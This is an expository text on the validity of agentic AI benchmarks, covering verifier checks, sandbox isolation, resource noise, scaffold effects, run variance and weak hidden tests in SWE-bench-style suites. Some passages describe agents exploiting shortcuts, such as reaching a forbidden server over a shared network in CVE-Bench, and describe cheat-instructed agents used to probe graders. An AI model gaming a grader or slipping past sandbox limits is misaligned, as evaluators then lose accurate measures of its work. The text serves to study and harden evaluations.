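Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a trustworthy grade. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts violate this condition. Outcome validity means the verifier reports a pass if and only if the agent has done the task. Tests violate this condition if they are weak enough to pass wrong work or strict enough to fail correct work.

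The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and how authors report their results. Of ten widely used benchmarks checked against it, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

Zhu and colleagues' best-known example comes from tau-bench, where some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. A program that returns an empty reply also leaves it unchanged, and passes 38% of the airline tasks, while a real agent based on GPT-4o solved 35%. They present this as a failure of task validity, because the program passes without using the ticket rules, but the checklist items that tau-bench violates here are about outcome validity. The two conditions are evidently hard to separate in practice.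 The fix in this case would probably be in the verifier, which could also require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why the change is impossible.

A do-nothing run would have exposed the problem before release. It is one of five checks that a task should survive:

| Check | Required result | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | pass | impossible task, broken environment, tests that reject correct work |
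| Run an agent that does nothing | fail | tests that check too little |
| Run an agent told to cheat | fail | answers or grader within the agent's reach |
| Grade the same work several times | same verdict each time | tests that depend on timing or chance |
| Have an expert compare instruction and tests | same requirements in both | missing or unstated demands |

Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide to writing Terminal-Bench tasks, requires both the reference run and the do-nothing run. The verifier as a whole must fail the do-nothing run, but individual tests may pass, because regression tests are supposed to pass on untouched code. For GameSWE, Shen and colleagues checked the regression tests and the fail-to-pass tests separately.

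Repeated runs matter more as the number of tests grows. Suppose a task has 770 tests, the median in ProgramBench, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing a correct program. A correct program would then pass them all only about 46% of the time (0.999^770). A few repeated runs would miss most of these unstable tests because each fails so rarely.

Ordinary agents can also help check tasks. If capable agents fail a task that should be easy, it may be impossible, and if they always pass a hard one, it may have a shortcut. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents always succeeded at one attack, making a website contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could contact the server themselves because it was on the same network. Closing that route lowered the success rate by 10%.

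Checking that the instruction matches the tests is the hardest part to automate. A Terminal-Bench 2.0 task called query-optimize asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required the output of Spark SQL, a different system. A reference solution written to satisfy the tests would pass despite this mismatch. For GameSWE, a human reviewer played through each task to confirm that the description matched the game and that the tests checked what it described. Shen and colleagues kept 150 of 250 candidate tasks, although they also excluded some because their difficulty did not match the rest.

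Terminal-Bench 3.0 combines most of these checks. A judge model and a human reviewer assess each task proposal. The finished task then goes through automatic checks, review by an agent, and trial runs with the reference solution, leading agents, and an agent told to cheat. Subject experts check whether the task is realistic and whether the verifier matches the instruction.

### Tests against many patches

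The reference and do-nothing runs test a verifier on one correct solution and one obviously wrong one. Real submissions include plausible mistakes and correct solutions that look nothing like the reference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured how much this matters for tests that models write. They collected 82,579 patches by coding agents for 619 tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro. Of these, 27,749 were correct and 54,830 were wrong according to the benchmarks' official tests.

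Twelve coding agents then wrote tests for the same issues. Lu and colleagues ran each agent's tests on the faulty code, the reference solution and all the collected patches for that task. For each task they recorded

- *g*, which is 1 if the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference solution, and 0 otherwise
- *w*, the share of wrong patches that the tests reject
- *c*, the share of correct patches that the tests accept

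The strictest score counts only the tasks on which the tests make no mistake at all:

joint validation rate = tasks with *g* = *w* = *c* = 1 ÷ all tasks

| Model that wrote the tests | *g* = 1 | Average *w* | Average *c* | Joint validation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

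These three had the highest joint rates, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. A benchmark author who checked tests only against the faulty code and the reference solution would have accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's tests for 59% of the tasks. Yet on an average task, its tests rejected half of the correct patches. The earlier study *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found the same tendency to reject in tests for short programs.

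The joint rate makes the tests look worse than they are, because a task has an average of 133 patches and one error counts as failure. If errors were independent, tests that judged each patch correctly 98% of the time would get all 133 right on only about 7% of tasks. Lu and colleagues also removed the issues that every model in a trial group found easy to reproduce. The averages for *w* and *c* are a better guide to how the tests would work as a filter.

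The labels have limits too. In one example, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution, but they rejected only 66% of the wrong patches and accepted only 49% of the correct ones. The model's tests did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and they required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not. The issue mentions neither point, so some of these "errors" are different readings of an incomplete instruction.

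ProgramBench's tests may well be better than SWEPatchTest's, because the model that wrote them could run a finished program to see the right behaviour, whereas the models in SWEPatchTest had to infer it from the issue.

Stricter checks are possible when other solutions exist. When Shen and colleagues added 140 regression tests to GameSWE for a follow-up study, they required each new test to pass twice on the initial code, or on a substitute if that code could not load. The test also had to pass twice on the reference solution and once on every other known solution. Finally, it had to fail on a copy of the reference solution with a deliberately introduced bug. This failure shows that the test can catch a realistic mistake, which a do-nothing run cannot show.

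### Repairing a released benchmark

Tasks can still be faulty after careful review. People wrote the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and according to Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, its makers had already dropped tasks that no longer gave reproducible results, such as one that involved downloading a YouTube video. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re then audited the benchmark with automatic checks and a judge model, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks.

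Terminal-Bench (2026) published the repaired tasks as version 2.1. Nine tasks had relied on something online that changed after release. Eight had allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that did not match their tests, as in query-optimize. Many corrections started with user reports, and work by the Chinese company Z.AI contributed to 11 of them.

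The repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points, which is about 11 tasks out of 89. They left the order of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues compared nearly unchanged. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958. If no agents are tied, it is calculated as

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the number of places that an agent moved. For 19 agents, a value of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. Someone who wanted to know roughly which agents were best could have trusted the faulty version. Someone choosing between two neighbours in the ranking, or estimating how much of this work an agent could do, could not.

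Such defects also limit how high agents can score. Some tasks that no agent had solved became solvable after the repair, and by September 2026 the top entry on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard had reached 87.4%.

The nine tasks with outdated dependencies had worked when their authors built them, so no check before release could have caught the fault. OSWorld had the same problem because some of its tasks use live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, and Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now repeat their checks after release. In version 3.0 they also keep the files each agent submitted, so they can regrade old runs when they correct a verifier.

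## What infrastructure does a run need, and how much does it move the score?

Two teams can run the same model on the same tasks and report scores several points apart, because the computer the agent works on, the scaffold around the model and chance all affect how many tasks it solves. In one experiment, changing only the processor and memory limits moved a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points, often more than the gap between the top entries on a leaderboard.

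### One run from image to grade

Terminal-Bench runs in a program called Harbor. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, explain that developers had complained about slow evaluations and wanted to spread them over thousands of containers in the cloud. Harbor calls one agent's attempt at one task a trial. With a separate sandbox for grading, a trial goes as follows:

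1. Build an image from the recipe in the task folder. This is usually a Dockerfile, a text file that lists what to install.
2. Start a new sandbox from the image.
3. Attach the scaffold and give the agent its instruction.
4. Enforce the limits on time, processors, memory and network access.
5. When the agent stops or runs out of time, copy out the files that the task names as the finished work.
6. Start a second, clean sandbox and run the hidden tests on the copied files. The test script writes the grade to a file as a number.
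7. Store the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, along with the submitted files and the test logs.

Harbor (2026) added a second sandbox for grading in May 2026. Task authors have to opt in to it; otherwise, the tests run in the sandbox where the agent worked. With a clean sandbox, task authors can install the verifier's software in advance, so a failed download during grading doesn't spoil a good result. The second sandbox also separates the agent from the grader.

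The drawback is that the verifier can access only the copied files. If a task requires a working web server, the tests can't check the server that the agent left running. The agent has to save everything needed to start the server, and the verifier has to start it again.

### Where the scaffold runs

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps the model and the scaffold outside the sandbox. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect sends the model's commands into the sandbox and returns the output. The sandbox therefore needs no network connection, even though the model runs on a company's servers.

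Harbor can instead install a complete agent product in the container. This lets a team test the same product customers use, but the container must then connect to the model's provider.

Some of Inspect's default settings can affect a score. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* distinguishes expected errors from unexpected ones. If a command runs too long or lacks permission, Inspect can report this to the model, which may recover. If the connection to the container fails, Inspect ends the attempt and records an error, so that an unreliable network isn't mistaken for an incapable agent.

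When a command prints more than 10 megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and report no error, so a grading script may read an incomplete result. Inspect's automatic container configuration blocks network access, but a custom configuration replaces all of it, including the block. Web search tools still work when the container's network access is blocked, because they run outside the sandbox.

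Running many sandboxes at once saves time but can overload the machine. Inspect's default limit for container sandboxes is twice the number of available processors. UK AISI warns that running close to the container system's limits can cause evaluations to fail.

### Containers and virtual machines

All containers on a machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that takes control of the kernel controls everything on that machine. Stronger sandboxes put another layer between the agent and the shared kernel. *Isolation Levels* explains this for the platform on which METR, an evaluation organisation, runs Inspect.

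| Sandbox | What handles the agent's requests to the operating system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | the host machine's kernel | weakest protection for the host |
| gVisor | a substitute kernel that runs as a program on the host | no graphics processors (GPUs) |
| MicroVM, such as Kata or Nitro | a separate kernel in a small virtual machine | no GPUs, tighter memory limits, some programs fail |
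| Full virtual machine, such as Proxmox | a complete operating system of its own | a whole system to start, and no Dockerfile |

Without GPUs, many machine-learning tasks can't run. METR's platform can still run tasks that need a GPU, but the part that needs it runs in an ordinary container. On Nitro, a web browser won't start unless its own sandbox is switched off, and older 32-bit programs don't run by default.

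Kata can also be slow in its most restricted form, because the system records each program before letting it start. In a test on half a processor, a loop started about 35 programs a second, compared with 410 on Kata without this recording. An agent that compiles a large project in many small steps could lose much of its time limit to these delays.

An ordinary container is probably enough for most coding tasks. UK AISI says its main current concern is that agents will accidentally damage infrastructure, and it recommends Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. It treats protecting the host, controlling the network and choosing tools as three separate decisions. For example, a virtual machine with open internet access protects the host well but still lets the agent look up a published solution.

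### Six resource settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 experiment that began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how the system enforced each task's resource specification. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the specified amount, so the system killed a 2-gigabyte container if it briefly needed slightly more. The leaderboard's sandbox provider allowed such brief excesses.

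Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification (1×) to no limit. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the specification | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Errors dropped clearly between 1× and 3×. If the setting had no effect, the probability of a drop at least this large would be less than 0.1% (p < 0.001). The changes in the score, however, were small enough to be noise. Most of the attempts that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution when it ran out of memory.

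Beyond 3×, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The drop in errors could explain less than half of that rise, even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded. The agents were also solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had prevented, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. Anthropic reports a significance test for the whole 6-point rise but not for the part beyond 3×, so the turning point at 3× is less certain than the overall effect.

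In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing Python's usual data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, and a generous one favours agents that make good use of heavy tools. Both abilities are reasonable to measure, but changing the limit changes which one the task tests.

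Anthropic recommends that benchmark authors specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher hard limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, setting the hard limit at 3× the guaranteed amount kept the score difference within noise and removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. This advice is harder to follow on a Nitro microVM, which can't exceed its memory allocation even briefly.

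A second experiment varied the memory available for 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 samples of each. Scores rose with every increase, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, so a smaller effect is plausible.

### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, released in August 2026. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses the task or exceeds its maximum output length.

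The same release removed eight tasks, leaving 66, and fixed 19. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Terminal-Bench also changed what its version numbers mean. In a version x.y.z, each number tells people with older results what to do:

- A change in x means rerun. The agent's tasks, files, tools or resources have changed, so old attempts are no longer comparable.
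- A change in y means regrade. Only the verifier has changed, so the new tests can grade the stored work.
- A change in z means reuse. The old grades still stand, for example after a correction to the documentation.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 got a new major version number because it changed both the resources and the set of tasks. The benchmark's instructions still listed version 4.0.0 in early November 2026. Regrading is far cheaper than rerunning because it needs no model calls, but it works only if someone kept the submitted files.

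### Ten runs of the same agent

Even with identical resources, an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this affects scores on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two scaffolds with two sampling settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs.

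The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, so a 2-point gain in one run after changing an agent is weak evidence that the change helped.

The variation remained even at temperature 0, one of the two sampling settings, where a model should always choose its most likely next word. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the hardware divides and groups the calculations, can still change a word, and every later step builds on that word.

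In one Django task at temperature 0, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in one file and inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a folder, studied more of the code and solved the task.

Larger differences occur in tasks with partial credit. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across runs. The software started from the same state each time, so the difference did not come from leftover data.

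Repeating the benchmark makes the average more precise. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the number of runs needed for each agent is roughly

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the improvement to detect. With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same figures.

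Smaller benchmarks are noisier. If the results of different tasks are independent, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes about 4 points on 66 similar tasks. Averaging the five attempts per task that Terminal-Bench's official command requests would reduce this to slightly below 2 points. By the same calculation, Anthropic's 1.54-point difference on SWE-bench is about one and a half times its standard error. Chance could explain it, although the score's steady rise with each increase in memory suggests a real effect. These estimates are rough because the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested were much weaker than current ones, and scores vary less when an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails each task.

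### At least once or every time

An average also conceals how reliable an agent is. Pass@k requires only one success in *k* attempts. Its counterpart pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with tau-bench, is the chance that all *k* succeed. In the notation of the pass@k formula, with *c* successes in *n* attempts at a task, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Four of them contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so

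pass@3 = 1 − 4 ÷ 120 = 96.7%

pass^3 = 20 ÷ 120 = 16.7%

Both measures equal 60% when *k* is 1. The first matters to a programmer who can test three patches and keep the one that works, and the second to a shop whose agent must handle three refunds correctly in a row.

Agents with the same average can differ widely on these measures. If one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. If another solves every task in five of ten attempts, its pass@5 is 99.6% and its pass^5 is 0.4%. Real agents fall in between, as two examples from Bjarnason and colleagues show:

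| Model and scaffold | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

### Same model, different scaffold

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested several models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, with OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in Terminus-2 and 50.7% in Codex.

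*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example for the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful progress in models, so readers could easily mistake the effect of an undisclosed scaffold change for an improvement in the model.

Changing the scaffold can even reverse the ranking of two models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four general-purpose scaffolds on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a leaner scaffold, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each task counted once, so chance could explain Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands, but it is very unlikely to explain GPT's lead of 19 in PI.

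The transcripts suggest that much depends on how a scaffold reports errors to the model. PI sets no time limit on a command unless the model sets one. If a command hangs, the model receives nothing to react to, and 34 runs on two of the study's benchmarks got stuck this way. GPT did well in PI partly because it set its own time limits on most commands.

OpenHands has a different weakness. It stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, and this rule ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and in a fourth scaffold, openJiuwen.

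A model doesn't always score highest with its own company's scaffold. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex didn't give GPT its highest score on any of them.

Other comparisons found much smaller effects on scores. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in three scaffold settings on 36 AI research tasks, with three runs of each. The models ranked in the same order in every setting. Each model's best result of three barely changed with the scaffold, and its average changed somewhat more.

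*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could be due to chance. But the scaffolds failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

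These results are compatible if the scaffold matters most when it is badly suited to how a particular model behaves. Scores would then differ little between well-matched scaffolds, but one poor match could lower a score by dozens of points.

### What a full run costs

A full run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 used 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Claude Sonnet 5. If each run made five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, Opus used about 20 million tokens per attempt and Sonnet about 65 million.

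The totals are so large because many scaffolds resend the whole history to the model at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history grows to 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, so the token count is only a rough guide to the bill.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard lists the cost of each full run. It gives a slightly higher token count for Opus 5 than Terminal-Bench does. The last column below shows the cost per successful attempt, again assuming five attempts per task.

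| Model | Score | Tokens | Cost of full run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% ± 3.1 | 8.0 billion | $4,700 | $22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% ± 2.8 | 1.5 billion | $3,300 | $17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% ± 3.1 | 1.5 billion | $600 | $3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9% ± 3.2 | 6.9 billion | $6,100 | $34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.4% ± 3.1 | 21.6 billion | $9,600 | $235 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same score, but Astra's run cost more than five times as much. Sonnet 5's run was the most expensive and the least successful of the five. Its configuration may partly explain this result, because the model often exceeded its maximum output length and Terminal-Bench had not enabled the setting that allows longer outputs.

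The scaffold also affects cost and token use. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it also solved fewer tasks. Vats and Golev report an even larger gap in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of that gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev acknowledge may differ. For one model, Goose's reported total works out to roughly 750 tokens per step, which is implausibly low for a scaffold that resends its history.

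A full run costs several thousand dollars, so most research groups can't afford the 36 repetitions needed to detect a 1-point improvement. Many published comparisons therefore can't show whether a small difference is real, even when the researchers control the hardware carefully.

### What to publish with a score

A reader can interpret a score only if its publisher states at least the following:

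- the exact model and its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons
- the scaffold, its version, and any changes to its default limits
- the benchmark version and any tasks left out
- the guaranteed and maximum memory and processors, the time limit, and the network access allowed
- the number of attempts per task, whether the score is their average or the best of them, and the margin of error
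- the number of infrastructure errors, and whether the team reran those attempts or counted them as failures
- the cost of the run

CAIS reports much of the hardware information for its SWE-Bench Pro results: 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory per task, with 100 minutes each for the agent and the verifier. Publishers who use a benchmark version with fixed resources, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, and leave its settings unchanged don't have to repeat many of these details. They still need to say how their system enforced the limits, because Anthropic's containers crashed under the same specification that worked on the official leaderboard. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until such details are available and matched.

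How a team treats errors can account for nearly that much by itself. Suppose an agent solves half of the attempts that run properly, and 5.8% of its attempts crash for unrelated reasons. The expected score is 50% if the team reruns the crashed attempts and 47.1% if it counts them as failures.

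## How often do hidden tests pass wrong work?

Hidden tests pass some wrong work even in a carefully controlled run, because they check only some of what the work should do. Recent estimates suggest that about 8% to 20% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. One study puts the figure at 29% for SWE-Bench Pro and 44% for a newer benchmark, DeepSWE. The estimates depend heavily on how researchers decide what the task required.

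### A password that is a number

In the SWE-bench task django__django-10973, the agent has to change how Django starts the command-line program of the database PostgreSQL. Django should pass on the password in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Environment variables must be strings of text, so the reference solution converts the password first:

`subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`

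Some agents left out the conversion:

`env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd`

The original test uses the password `'secret'`, which is already a string, so a patch passes whether or not it converts the password to a string. If a site's settings give the password as the number 123456, a patch without the conversion fails. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that had passed without the conversion.

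No practical number of tests can rule out every such mistake. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. Tests therefore have to sample. If a wrong program fails on a share *p* of all inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs all miss the error is

(1 − p)^n

If an error affects one input in a thousand, 1,000 random tests will miss it 37% of the time. Programmers choose test inputs more cleverly than random selection does, but they can only choose inputs they think of.

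### Coverage and mutation testing

Line coverage doesn't reveal the problem. The password test runs the faulty line, so that line counts as covered, although it never ran with a number.

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests catch mistakes. The tester makes a small deliberate error in a correct program, such as replacing `str(passwd)` with `passwd`, and runs the tests on this faulty copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The tester repeats this with many different errors and computes

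mutation score = killed mutants ÷ all mutants

A test with 123456 kills the password mutant, but the test with `'secret'` doesn't. No test should kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original program, so the tester has to identify such mutants and leave them out.

Coverage and mutation scores can differ widely. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), model-written tests ran nearly every line, but their mutation scores varied, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.11. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, also found a weak relationship among test suites by the same model. Coverage was more informative for comparing the averages of different models, where one version of it had a correlation of 0.82 with the mutation score.

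The deliberate errors used to compute mutation scores may not resemble the mistakes agents make. Researchers still disagree about how well the scores predict whether tests will find real bugs.

### Early attempts to add tests

In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues released EvalPlus, which gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. Some incorrect programs that had passed the original tests failed the larger set.

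The first checks of SWE-bench relied on people reading patches. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches that had passed all their tests, written by an agent based on GPT-4. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, or 27% in total.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write extra tests. When an agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results, two researchers decided whether the original tests were insufficient. They found 26 tasks with insufficient tests among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. In one task, a plotting library has to handle missing data in two lists, x and y. The original test removed values from both lists, so a patch that crashed when only x had missing values still passed.

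UTBoost also revealed errors in how SWE-bench reads test results. The script that extracts them from a log misreads entries that run over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. If the script records the wrong name for a test, a failure may not count. The lists of tests contained such errors for 271 of the 500 tasks, and a corrected script exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

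### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

SWE-ABS, a later project with the same lead author, rejected far more patches. Its starting point was 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, all by the top 30 agents at the end of 2025. UTBoost's added tests rejected 105 of them, and SWE-ABS's rejected 2,184, or 19.78%. For each task, the method works as follows:

1. A model reads the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, then writes new tests for unusual cases.
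2. The model reviews its tests for details that only the reference solution would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class.
4. The model writes tests for any of these lines that have not yet run.
5. A model writes up to two mutants of the reference solution that are meant to be wrong but still pass the original tests.
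6. Three models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference solution.
7. If a mutant that behaves the same fails the new tests, a model loosens them. If a wrong mutant passes, a model writes a test that rejects it and that the reference solution passes.

Adding tests aimed at mutants helped much more than adding tests for lines that had not run. The first batch of tests caught at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. The tests for lines that had not run raised this number to 198, and the tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251.

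### When the added tests require too much

An added test may reject a patch for lacking something the task never asked for. Steps 2 and 7 guard against this by loosening tests. The reference solution must also pass every test, but this is a weak safeguard because it will pass even a test that requires details found only in that solution and not in the task.

Yu and colleagues therefore inspected the SWE-ABS tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 tasks still had tests of this kind. One of these tasks is to stop the testing tool pytest from crashing when it displays raw bytes. The reference solution happens to cut the displayed text off at 42 characters, so one of the new tests required that limit. Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for the 53 tasks before computing the 19.78%. Without those tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, or 15.2% of all the patches.

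Loosening a test too much can also let wrong patches through, so *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) recommends checking that any repaired test accepts correct patches and rejects wrong ones.

The hand inspection is a serious safeguard but probably isn't enough. The people who built the method also judged its results, and some of their judgements are debatable, even the one in the password example. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the issue is a request for a new way to pass the password, with no mention of numeric passwords. Converting the password is good practice, but a patch without the conversion arguably fulfils the request.

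Such doubtful cases are common. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches by three agents. For 29.6% of the patches, they found tests on which the patch behaved differently from the reference solution. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, even with the issue, the test results, the agent's patch and the reference patch, though the benchmark's test suite had passed them all.

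*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, apparently without the hand corrections. SWE-ABS rejected 248 passing attempts, but the paper's own audit of each attempt agreed with only about half of these rejections. That audit can miss errors too, so some of the other rejections may also have been correct.

The 19.78% is therefore an estimate that could be wrong in either direction, because some of the rejected patches may be acceptable and some of the accepted ones may be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a patch that passes extra tests has only passed the tests run so far.

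### Effects on the ranking

The SWE-ABS tests lowered the scores of the top 30 agents by an average of 14.56 points. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, and Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82.

The old ranking was fragile because all 30 scores lay within 8.4 points of each other. The drops ranged from 10.6 to 18.4 points, so they could easily change the order. Even rerunning the benchmark with the same tests would probably have changed some agents' ranks.

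Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models that all ran in the same simple scaffold and had original scores from 8% to 74.4%. No model moved more than three places in the ranking, and the rank correlation is about 0.99. Weak tests therefore inflated these models' scores but had little effect on their order.

### SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-ABS caught at least one bad patch in 97 of 150 sampled tasks. An independent audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks found that overly lenient tests were the most common fault.

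One of the audited tasks is to change the forum software NodeBB so that people can register with an invitation but no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. NodeBB's developers had only adjusted existing tests to fit the changed code, and the benchmark used them to test the feature.

SWE-Bench Pro also gives agents a list of requirements, so that the tests don't depend on details an agent couldn't know. The audit found that these lists often contain much more than the tests check. Claude wrote at least some of the audit's assessments, so they would be more convincing with evidence from running the code.

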